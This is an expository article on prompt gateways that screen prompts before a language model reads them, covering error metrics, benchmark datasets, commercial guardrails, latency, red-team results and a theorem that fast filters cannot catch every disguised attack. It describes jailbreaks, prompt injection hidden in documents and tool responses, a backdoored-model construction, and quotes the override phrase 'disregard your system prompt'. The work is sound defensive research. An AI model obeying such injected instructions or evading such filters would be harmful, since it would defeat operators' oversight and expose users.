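# Screening prompts before a language model reads them: shallow classifiers, hidden-state probes and generative guards

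## What a prompt gateway does and how its errors are counted

A prompt gateway is software that checks a user's prompt before a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, starts to process it. The model that would answer the prompt is called the target model. Operators use gateways to stop requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon, and prompts that try to make the model break its own rules. A gateway is a classifier that misses some harmful prompts and stops some harmless ones. Most of the choices in building one depend on how many errors of each kind, how much expense and how much delay the operator will accept.

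Researchers use several names for such components. In *SoK*, a survey of defences for language models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call them guardrails, a word that also covers checks on the model's answers. In *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 products and models, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) call them supervision systems. A prompt gateway is the input half of such a system and screens only the prompt.

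### The path of one prompt

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a Python process?" into a company's chatbot. The text goes first to the gateway, which typically computes a score between 0 and 1 estimating the probability of harm and compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the prompt passes to the target model. Otherwise, the gateway blocks it and the user gets a fixed refusal. The formal definition in Wang and colleagues allows only these two outcomes. A gateway with two thresholds also escalates prompts with middling scores to a slower, more careful check.

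After the tokenizer splits a passed prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the target model processes it in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model runs all the tokens through its layers in one pass, stores intermediate results for each in the key-value cache, and produces the first token of its answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each new token needs another pass, but the model reuses the cached results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, as *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) explains. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, so computing speed limits it. Decoding is sequential and reads the cache at every step, so memory access limits it, according to *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026).

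This matters for gateways because several of them are language models too. A gateway that needs only one pass over the prompt requires only a prefill. Writing out a verdict also requires decoding, and may require a great deal of it if the gateway reasons first.

A check is pre-ingestion if it ends before the target model begins prefill, when it starts processing the prompt. Not every input check meets this condition. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that operators can often hide the delay of an input check by running it alongside the main request. The target may then start processing the prompt before the verdict arrives, in which case the operator can still withhold the answer but can't save all of the computation. A pre-ingestion check adds its whole running time to the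 user's wait, and it saves all of the target's computation on every prompt it blocks.

A harmful prompt that passes the gateway may still do no harm, because the target model may refuse it. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows it and the target then writes a harmful answer. Detection figures for gateways do not take the target's answer into account. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. Only 3 met a stricter test of whether anyone could act on them. The team therefore presents its results as attack prompts detected and makes no claim about harm prevented.

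### Harmful requests and attempts at manipulation

A request can be harmful without using any trick, as in "How do I build a pipe bomb?" A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the target model's safety training, such as by putting the same question in a role-play or in Base64 encoding. Prompt injection is text that overrides instructions the model should trust, such as the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by its mechanism. Some attacks fit both definitions. Forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, even though the resulting text isn't dangerous. A role-play that gets forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override.

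An injection may be worded innocently, which leaves a classifier that has learned to recognize dangerous subjects with little evidence to detect it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) attributes the problem to "instruction-boundary confusion", the model's failure to tell information from commands.

Training for one of these tasks can leave a classifier weak at another. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, trained a classifier on six older toxicity datasets together. It found 37% of the toxic prompts in their chatbot data but only 5% of the jailbreaks. Jailbreak detectors tend to make the opposite error, flagging harmless requests because they react to the wrapper. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak wrappers and labelled them harmless, since they were measuring harmful intent. On their jailbreak datasets, Lakera Guard, a commercial detector,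 caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Whether those flags count as errors is partly the operator's decision. A service might accept blocking harmless requests written in Base64, for example, because few people send them.

On prompt injection, the general-purpose language models in the same benchmark caught at most 69.2% of attacks, against 92.1% for PIGuard, a dedicated detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Such detection rates are hard to interpret without knowing what each classifier was asked to detect. Waibl and colleagues asked the general-purpose models about harm, not injection, and acknowledge that a more suitable question might narrow the gap.

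Builders have four designs to choose from:

- A shallow classifier is a simple statistical model, such as logistic regression, over word counts or over embeddings, the lists of numbers with which an existing model represents a text.
- An encoder guard is a small transformer, the kind of network that language models also use, which its builders fine-tune to output a probability of harm in one pass without writing text.
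- A hidden-state probe is a small classifier whose input is the internal activations of a language model as that model processes the prompt.
- A generative guard is a language model that reads the prompt and writes its verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning.

### Counting errors on 1,000 prompts

Errors are counted the same way for every design. For example, if 1,000 prompts arrive and 50 are harmful, the classifier might flag 45 of the harmful prompts and 19 of the 950 harmless ones.

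| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Many papers call it the true-positive rate or the detection rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Some publications instead give the complement, 98%, which is called specificity. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 45 of 64, or 70%, so if the gateway blocks everything it flags, about three in ten blocked prompts are harmless. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.703 × 0.9 / (0.703 + 0.9) = 0.79. Accuracy is 97.6%, but it is nearly worthless as a measure because a gateway that passed every prompt would reach 95%.

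Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the table. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they fall when harmful prompts become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

All of these figures hold for one threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

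AUROC can mislead because it averages over thresholds no operator would use. If 38 of the 950 harmless prompts score above all 50 harmful ones and the other 912 score below them, AUROC is 912/950, or 0.96, which looks excellent. Yet an operator who tolerates false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts, nine of the 950, would have to set the threshold so high that the classifier catches no harmful prompts.

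Recall at a fixed 1% false-positive rate shows this directly. The tester scores a set of harmless prompts, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, and measures the share of harmful prompts that score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for several detectors that use a model's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Meta's Llama-3 model, its AUROC averaged 0.962 over twelve families of jailbreak. It caught 74.2% of the attacks when the threshold allowed 5% false positives, and 17.4% when it allowed 1%. Recall can also change abruptly with the threshold. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, it rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because that family's scores were clustered just below the original threshold.

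Calibration is a separate matter from ranking. If an operator wants to treat a score of 0.9 as a probability, about nine in ten of the prompts with that score ought to be harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier departs from this. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, sort a classifier's verdicts into bins of equal width by the confidence attached to them and compute

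ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where N is the number of verdicts, Bₘ is the set of verdicts in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose the classifier in the example attaches a confidence of 0.95 to each of its 1,000 verdicts. With ten bins, all the verdicts fall into the top one. Of these, 976 are right, so ECE is |0.976 − 0.95| = 0.026, or 2.6%. This is well below the 10% above which Liu and colleagues regard calibration as poor. But only 70% of the 64 "harmful" verdicts are right, 25 points below the stated confidence. When most traffic is harmless, the many correct "harmless" verdicts can hide poor calibration on flagged prompts, so it helps to compute the error for those separately. A guard can also be poorly calibrated despite a high F1. WildGuard, one of the generative guards in Liu and colleagues' study, had an F1 of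 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts.

### WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest

Three public test sets recur in evaluations of gateways, and their make-up explains a good deal about the scores that people report on them.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built WildGuardTest from prompts written by language models. They generated direct harmful requests across 13 kinds of risk, and direct harmless requests that resemble harmful ones or touch on sensitive subjects. They then turned requests of both kinds into adversarial prompts by adding two to seven jailbreak tactics taken from real chat logs. Three annotators judged every item, and the majority decided its label. The paper's breakdown by risk adds up to 1,699 prompts, 945 harmless and 754 harmful, though another table lists 810 harmful ones. Artificial Analysis also scored 1,699 prompts. Of that total,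 796 are adversarial.

WildGuardTest is therefore well suited to comparing a classifier's recall on direct and disguised requests, but less suited to ranking classifiers with similar scores. Annotators agreed only moderately on whether prompts were harmful (a Fleiss kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a lead of a point or two may reflect only noise in the labels. The prompts also came from the same process as WildGuard's training data, which gives an advantage to any classifier trained on that data. Machine-written prompts can also favour a classifier related to the model that wrote them. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After Waibl and colleagues paraphrased the machine-written prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

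ToxicChat contains 10,166 opening prompts that people sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Lin and colleagues labeled 7.10% of them as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks, then split the set randomly into training and test halves. ToxicChat is the only one of these sets with a realistic mix of harmless traffic, so it gives the most believable false-positive rate. However, the traffic is old, more than 99% English, and limited to the first turn of each conversation. Its label is toxicity, which is not the same as a request for dangerous help. The test half has only about 90 jailbreaks, so missing one lowers jailbreak recall by more than a percentage point.

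The false-positive rate on ToxicChat also depends on whether the test includes prompts that no person labelled. To save work, Lin and colleagues labelled a large block of prompts non-toxic without human review because Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave them very low scores. They evaluate classifiers only on the prompts that people labelled. Rao and colleagues list ToxicChat with 2,491 harmless and 362 harmful prompts, which fits the size of this human-labelled part. Artificial Analysis ran the full test half, which has 5,083 prompts. A classifier with 100 false alarms has a false-positive rate of 4% on the smaller version and about 2% on the larger one, provided it flags none of the easy extra prompts.

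*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system mistakes safe prompts for unsafe ones. It contains 250 safe questions with alarming vocabulary, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), safe targets ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), video games, definitions, historical events and the private data of fictional characters. Small edits turn these into 200 unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process. A classifier that reacts to single words will have trouble telling the safe questions from the unsafe ones.

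Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to find chat models that refuse too much, and others later adopted it for classifiers. They say it has "negative predictive power", meaning that failure on a type of prompt reveals a weakness but success does not prove a general strength. Every prompt is a single English sentence that is clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so XSTest provides no evidence about long prompts, other languages or dual-use prompts, which can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

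The size and balance of the sets also limit which error measures they can support. The last column of the table below gives the F1 score on each set for a hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on all three.

| Test set | Harmless | Harmful | Share harmful | False alarms allowed at 1% | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 945 | 754 | 44% | 9 | 0.94 |
| ToxicChat, full test half | about 4,720 | about 360 | 7% | 47 | 0.83 |
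| XSTest | 250 | 200 | 44% | 2 | 0.94 |

F1 scores of 0.83 on ToxicChat and 0.94 on XSTest can thus describe equally good performance. At a 1% false-positive rate, XSTest allows only two false alarms, so one oddly worded question can shift the threshold and the resulting recall. WildGuardTest allows nine, which makes its results only a little more stable. ToxicChat is large enough for the measurement, but the resulting threshold is specific to English-speaking visitors to a chatbot demo in the spring of 2023.

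## Deciding whether the check should be a separate model

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, so an operator could skip a separate check and rely on the target model to refuse. This adds no delay and no second system to maintain. The target model can also use all of its training and the whole conversation to assess each request. But jailbreaks are designed to make the target model comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

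Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes one classifier trained to screen prompts and another trained to screen answers. The researchers tested the target model with and without them, using jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen in training. The model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers in place.

Neither figure describes a prompt gateway in ordinary use. The 14% applies to jailbreaks, and a model would normally refuse a much larger share of requests that state their purpose openly. The 95% combines the effects of the prompt classifier, the answer classifier and the target model's own refusals. Still, the gap between them is wide enough to show that an operator who expects determined attackers can't rely on the model's refusals alone.

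The target's refusals remain useful behind a gateway, but they may add little against jailbreaks. Suppose a gateway catches 90 of 100 jailbreaks and the target refuses 14% of the ten that reach it. The target then answers between eight and nine of them. If it would refuse only jailbreaks that the gateway also catches, it answers all ten.

The target model's refusals are also hard to adjust. Changing them requires rewriting the model's instructions or retraining it, and either may alter how it answers other prompts. With a gateway that returns a score, the operator can move a threshold and see the effect on recall and false positives within minutes.

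### What an operator gains from a separate classifier

Many operators rent their target model through an application programming interface (API), which gives them no access to its weights or activations. They can't retrain the model's refusals at will, and they can't attach a hidden-state probe, because a probe depends on the internals of one particular model. They can use a separate classifier, because it needs only the prompt. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) argue for probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, but accept that external guards are the best option for an operator without access to the model's internals.

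One gateway can also protect several targets. Amazon's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a single set of safeguards for all the models offered through its Bedrock service. Google sells its gateway, Model Armor, for applications that run on other companies' clouds too. An operator who replaces the target can therefore keep the gateway, its thresholds and its logs. However, a prompt that gets past the gateway does more damage if the new target is more capable.

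The operator can retrain a separate classifier without changing the target. Sharma and colleagues made this easy by writing a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sets out permitted and forbidden content. A language model then generates training prompts and answers for each rule. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals. When a new danger appears, the team edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. Because the target doesn't change, nobody has to check whether it has become worse at other tasks.

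When an operator buys a gateway, the vendor decides when to retrain it. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and recommends that customers keep testing their configurations. Testing is useful because an update may change the scores, so a threshold tuned on last month's scores may no longer work as intended.

Finally, a blocked prompt costs no target compute if the check runs first. Whether this pays for the gateway depends on two quantities. Let c be the cost of screening one prompt, as a fraction of what the target spends on an average request, and let b be the share of prompts that the gateway blocks. The cost per request changes from 1 to

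c + (1 − b)

so the gateway saves money only if b is larger than c. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 64 of 1,000 prompts. It would pay for itself if screening cost less than 6.4% of an average request.

Even that estimate overstates the saving. If the target would have refused a blocked prompt in one sentence, the block saves only a prefill and a few dozen tokens of decoding. Part of the saving also comes from turning away legitimate users, since 19 of the 64 flagged prompts were harmless. For most services, the saved compute offsets some of the cost of running the gateway but is a weak reason to install one.

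The first Constitutional Classifiers used far more compute than they saved by blocking requests. Sharma and colleagues reported that the two classifiers raised inference compute, the computation spent on running models for users, by 23.7%. The system would have to block almost a quarter of all traffic to save that much. A prompt classifier alone would have added less, since the 23.7% also covers screening answers.

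Refusals on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. Most of the extra refusals were probably mistakes, because the classifiers screened for chemical-weapons content, which few users ask about. Some may have been correct, so the increase is not exactly a false-positive rate.

Anthropic's researchers have disagreed about whether these drawbacks were acceptable. Sharma and colleagues called the system viable for deployment. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same two drawbacks had limited the earlier system's viability, and presented a two-stage system that needs much less compute.

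### The delay from a serial or a parallel check

A serial check finishes before the application calls the target. A parallel check starts at the same moment as the target, and the application holds back the answer until the verdict arrives. Let g be the time the gateway needs to return a verdict, including any trip over the network, and f the time the target needs to produce its first token. For a prompt that passes, the user waits

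serial: g + f

parallel: max(g, f)

before any text appears. The serial check adds g and the parallel one max(0, g − f), which is zero whenever the verdict arrives before the first token.

Khatri and colleagues give a similar sum for a service that also screens answers, adding the times of the prompt filter, the target and the answer filter, plus two network terms. They also cite guard-model measurements ranging from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. The table applies both ends of that range, and a value in between, to a hypothetical target that produces its first token after 400 milliseconds.

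| Gateway time | Wait with serial check | Added delay | Wait with parallel check | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 404 ms | 4 ms | 400 ms | 0 |
| 150 ms | 550 ms | 150 ms | 400 ms | 0 |
| 1,430 ms | 1,830 ms | 1,430 ms | 1,430 ms | 1,030 ms |

With the fastest gateway, users wouldn't notice whether the check runs in parallel. Running it in parallel removes the whole delay from a gateway that takes 150 milliseconds, but only 400 milliseconds from one that takes 1,430, and the user still waits more than three times as long as without a gateway.

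Only a serial check screens the prompt before the target model reads it. If the two run in parallel, the target has finished its prefill and decoded for about a second by the time the slowest gateway in the table returns a verdict. An operator who can cancel the request at that point still avoids generating the rest of a long answer.

Withholding the text may not be enough if the target is an agent, a language model that can also use tools such as email or a database, because an operator can't recall an email the agent has already sent. OpenAI's software kit for building agents can run the check in parallel with the agent, which is the default, or block the agent until the check finishes. Its documentation warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a parallel check flags the prompt. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the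 agent would be too costly or risky, and running the check in parallel when speed matters more than wasted work.

### What three commercial gateways screen, and when

The documentation for commercial gateways usually makes clear which text they screen, but it is less precise about whether the target model has already started running when the verdict arrives.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails screens the user's input and then the model's response. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer combines several policies, such as content filters, denied topics, word filters and filters for sensitive information. The service checks the input against all of them at once to reduce delay. If the input violates any policy, the service discards the model's inference and sends the user a fixed message. If the input passes, the service checks the response in the same way and can replace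 it or mask parts of it. It does not screen the intermediate reasoning that some models produce before an answer.

It is unclear from the word "discarded" whether the target model had already started on the prompt. Either way, when a guardrail blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the evaluation and not for the target model, as if the check had run first. An operator who needs to be certain of the order could submit messages through a separate checking interface, described in AWS's *Concepts*, and call the target only after the result comes back.

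Google's Model Armor has the most explicit documentation of the order in which the check and the model run. Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor* explains that the application sends the prompt to Model Armor, receives a list of violations and then decides what to do. The check therefore runs before the model reads the prompt, provided the application waits for the result and acts on it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* distinguishes two modes. In "inspect and block", a prompt that violates the policy does not reach the target. In "inspect only", Model Armor records the violation but lets the prompt through. Google recommends starting with "inspect only" because it lets an operator count how many real prompts "inspect and block" would have stopped.

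Google also advises customers to configure prompt and answer screening separately, so that prompt screening focuses on malicious input, injections and jailbreaks, while answer screening checks for leaked data, harmful or off-brand text, and malicious links.

Azure Prompt Shields has a narrower purpose, which is to detect attempts to manipulate the model. Microsoft divides these into two kinds. "User prompt attacks" come from the user, and Prompt Shields scans for them in the user's input. "Document attacks" are instructions that a third party has hidden in a document, email or web page, and Prompt Shields scans for them in both the user's input and tool responses, the material that an agent's tools return. For both kinds, the operator chooses whether Prompt Shields blocks the text or only adds a note to the result.

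A check on a tool response comes after the target model has started the task, because the target called the tool, but it can still keep instructions hidden in the response from reaching the model. Microsoft describes an application that analyses user prompts before it generates content. That description fits both a serial check and one that ends after prefill but before decoding, so it doesn't settle whether the check finishes before the model reads the prompt.

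| Gateway | Text screened | If it flags a prompt | Pre-ingestion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | User input, model response | Fixed message, no charge for the target | Not clear from the documentation |
| Google Model Armor | Prompt, model response | Log entry only, or log entry and block | Yes, if the application waits and blocks |
| Azure Prompt Shields | User input, documents, tool responses | Note only, or block | Not clear from the documentation |

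None of this documentation gives recall or false-positive rates. Khatri and colleagues cite several studies in which crafted prompts evaded commercial detectors, so a commercial gateway needs the same testing as one built in-house.

### Harm that appears only in the answer

A prompt gateway decides before the model answers, but some harm arises only in the answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who asks for a plan to cut costs and receives one that quietly recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. Thousands of honest users might make the same request, so no threshold on the prompt's score would help. The same is true when an ordinary question leads the model to reveal someone's private data or include a link to a fraudulent site.

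A gateway may also lack the earlier part of the conversation. Without it, "And how much of it would I need?" could be a harmless question about flour or an alarming one about poison. Model Armor screens every prompt and response as a separate, single-turn request. AWS's checking interface accepts a sequence of messages, so an application can include earlier turns, though longer inputs generally take more compute to screen.

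Adding an answer classifier deals with the first problem, but leaves open whether the two classifiers should work separately. An answer may look harmless when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues compared the two arrangements. Their older system used one classifier for prompts and another that received only answers. The newer one used a single "exchange classifier", which first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the target generates the answer.

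The team paid people to attack both systems. The attackers had to find a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Each system's threshold was set so that the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot traffic.

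| | Separate classifiers | Joint classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find such a method | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Classifier compute | baseline | about 50% more |
| Target model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

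The joint classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query. Cunningham and colleagues explain that some attacks could be recognized only after the target model started to answer.

The counts are small, though. If both systems had the same underlying rate and each vulnerability arose independently, the joint classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about one time in four. The single 100-hour method is even weaker evidence about how long an attacker would need.

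The two systems in the comparison also protected different models and used classifiers of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in protected models mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's strength depends largely on the strength of its classifiers. The difference in classifier size is harder to dismiss. The prompt classifier and the joint classifier both came from Claude Haiku 3.5, while the separate answer classifier was a smaller model. This explains the extra compute, and some of the improvement may come from having a larger model read the answers. A fairer test would use a separate answer classifier of the same size as the joint classifier.

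The result is therefore suggestive evidence for reading the prompt and answer together, but it does little to weaken the case for a prompt gateway. The joint classifier first classifies the prompt alone, so an operator can still check the prompt before the model reads it, then check the full exchange. The team used its existing prompt classifier as the joint classifier, without any special training for the new role.

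### A theorem about filters much faster than the target

A separate filter is worth having only if it takes less compute to run than the target. Ball and colleagues point out that an operator with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the target, but would then need something to check the filter. They also prove that filters much faster than the target can't protect every possible target.

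The theorem concerns a filter whose builders may query the target as often as they like during training, but which has no full access to the target's weights and architecture when it is in use. It also makes two assumptions:

- There is a source of innocent prompts, G, with enough variety that nobody could simply list them all. The filter has to accept most of these prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.
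- Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set number of computing steps that have to follow one another, so extra processors don't help. The formal proof uses a puzzle from 1996 whose security cryptographers believe in but have not proved.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any language model M that spends up to about t steps on each token, there is a modified model, M′, and a source of adversarial prompts, G′, with three properties. M′ responds to prompts from G′ almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful requests behind them. M′ behaves exactly like M on nearly all innocent prompts, which come from a source G. And for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, no filter whose running time is o(t^ε), meaning that it grows more slowly than t^ε as t increases, can distinguish between prompts from G′ and prompts from G with more than a small advantage.

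The advantage is the share of adversarial prompts that the filter flags (recall) minus the share of innocent prompts that it flags (the false-positive rate). If the advantage is close to zero, a filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts catches only slightly more than 1% of adversarial ones. Its ROC curve lies almost on the diagonal, like that of random guessing. Neither more training data nor a different threshold would help.

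The theorem proves only that at least one such pair of model and prompt source exists for every M and G. Ball and colleagues built their pair for the proof, and they concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived. Estimating a failure rate would require a particular target model, a particular gateway and a sample of the prompts that attackers send to it. The theorem involves none of these, so it can't be used to work out what share of attacks on a given commercial model a given gateway misses.

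The speed condition also excludes a gateway that uses only one hundredth of the target's compute, because its running time still grows in proportion to t, which is faster than t^ε. Ball and colleagues prove two further theorems that apply to such filters, and even to filters slower than the target. But these theorems require a target that cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by holding the private half of a key pair whose public half the attacker uses.

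Ball and colleagues defend such constructions by pointing out that computer security has a history of weaknesses that looked artificial but later became real. In 2016, thieves took more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum contracts, which are programs that control digital money. People had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a reason not to ignore the theorem, but it doesn't show how likely a similar failure is in a language model.

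Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that its intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. Their proof supports this for the filters it covers, if "safe" means a guarantee that holds for every target. The proof is compatible with the large reduction in successful jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues measured on one target. It also doesn't favour relying on the target's own refusals, since the target M′ complies with the harmful requests. An operator can report how many attacks a fast gateway caught in a test, but should not promise that it will stop every attack on whatever model it protects.

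## Building a shallow classifier from words or embeddings

A shallow classifier usually takes the least compute to train and run of the four designs. The builder collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless, turns each into word counts or an embedding, and fits a simple model to predict the label.

### Word counts weighted by TF-IDF

The first method starts by listing all the words in the training prompts. Most builders add bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words such as "system prompt". Each prompt then becomes a vector with one entry for every term on the list, nearly all of them zero.

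Raw counts would give "the" more influence than "poison", so the recipe multiplies each count by a measure of how rare the term is. The product is called TF-IDF, for term frequency–inverse document frequency. For a term t in a prompt d,

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of training prompts and df(t) is the number of training prompts that contain t. This is the default version in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, which then scales every vector to length 1 so that long prompts don't get larger values. In a training set of 10,000 prompts, a word that occurs in 9,000 of them has an idf of 1.1, and a word that occurs in 50 has an idf of 6.3.

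Logistic regression gives each term a weight wₜ, adds up the weighted values and an intercept b, and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b + Σₜ wₜ × tf-idf(t, d)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights to make p high on the harmful examples and low on the harmless ones, with a penalty on large weights. Anyone can then inspect the weights to see which terms raised a prompt's score.

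Boosted trees are the usual alternative to logistic regression. They add up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike logistic regression on single words, a tree can respond to combinations of words, such as "poison" occurring together with "neighbour".

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) used TF-IDF and logistic regression to detect prompt injection. They trained on 27,093 prompts, counted single words and bigrams, and dropped terms that occurred in only one prompt or in more than 95% of them. Although the classifier takes no account of what a sentence means, it had an F1 of 0.966 on 3,918 held-out prompts and flagged 5.1% of the harmless ones.

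### The same words in a harmless and a harmful prompt

Consider a legal question and a request for help with a crime:

- Harmless: "Is it a crime to poison my neighbour's dog, and how do I report it?"
- Harmful: "How do I poison my neighbour's dog, and is it a crime to report it?"

The second prompt ends oddly, but it contains the same 15 words as the first, so every word count and TF-IDF value is the same. Suppose the weighted value of "poison" adds 2.6 to the sum, "crime" adds 0.5, "report" subtracts 0.3, the other words add nothing and the intercept is −1.4. Then z is 1.4 and p is 0.80 for both prompts. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.9 passes both. No choice of weights can separate the prompts, and neither can boosted trees, because any model gives the same output for the same input.

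Bigrams separate this pair because only the harmless prompt contains "to poison". But a negative weight on "to poison" would also lower the score of "What's the best way to poison my neighbour's dog?"

Real harmless and malicious prompts rarely match word for word, and the few words that differ can tip the sum, but the alarming words may still outweigh them. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, give legal and medical discussions as typical examples of harmless text that gets flagged this way. Shire and Kim's classifier, with a threshold of about 0.5, wrongly flagged two harmless requests about a legal research tool. One asked why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" was risky in such a tool and scored 0.717. The other asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist attempts to hijack the tool's role and scored 0.850.

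The weights explain these scores. Terms such as "system", "tool", "instructions", "disregard" and "hidden" had weights between 4.06 and 5.88, and people who discuss security use the same terms. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on security, system prompts and related subjects from public datasets, and the classifier flagged 46% of them. These prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so 46% is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in use. But flagging so many of them would be a serious problem for a service whose users are programmers or security staff.

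Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. Among the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate on these prompts was 24%. The problem also extends beyond word-count classifiers, since two encoder guards that Shire and Kim fine-tuned on the same data flagged 31% and 46% of these prompts.

### A frozen embedding in place of word counts

The second recipe replaces the word counts with an embedding. The embedding model is a small transformer that computes a vector for each token in the context of the others, then combines these into one vector for the whole prompt. The builder keeps this model's weights fixed, or "frozen", and fits logistic regression or boosted trees to the prompt vectors. With logistic regression, the formula for p stays the same, but z is now a weighted sum of the embedding's entries.

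The two prompts about the dog get different vectors because word order affects an embedding. A prompt that says "toxin" can also get a vector close to those of training examples that say "poison". The classifier can still be wrong, because embedding models generally place texts on the same subject close together, such as a legal question about poisoning and a request for instructions for poisoning someone.

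The choice of classifier seems to matter less once the embedding is chosen. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared a classifier trained on embeddings with a rule that measures a prompt's distance from typical harmful and harmless examples. Their accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points on two datasets and by 1.8 on a third. But the embedding model was fine-tuned for the task, so the result may not hold for frozen ones.

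### Reflex-Guard's accuracy and delay

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a gateway on a frozen embedding model and timed it. The model, BGE-small, has 33 million parameters and represents each prompt as a vector of 384 numbers. They trained seven classifiers on these vectors.

The training set had 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers, and 13,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval. The test set had another 2,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and 2,568 harmful ones from three other sources: 968 jailbreaks that people had shared, 800 variants of 100 standard harmful requests, and 800 Bengali prompts derived from 315 originals.

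All seven classifiers used a threshold of 0.25. The delays are for the whole pipeline, processing one prompt at a time on an NVIDIA T4, an inexpensive data-centre GPU.

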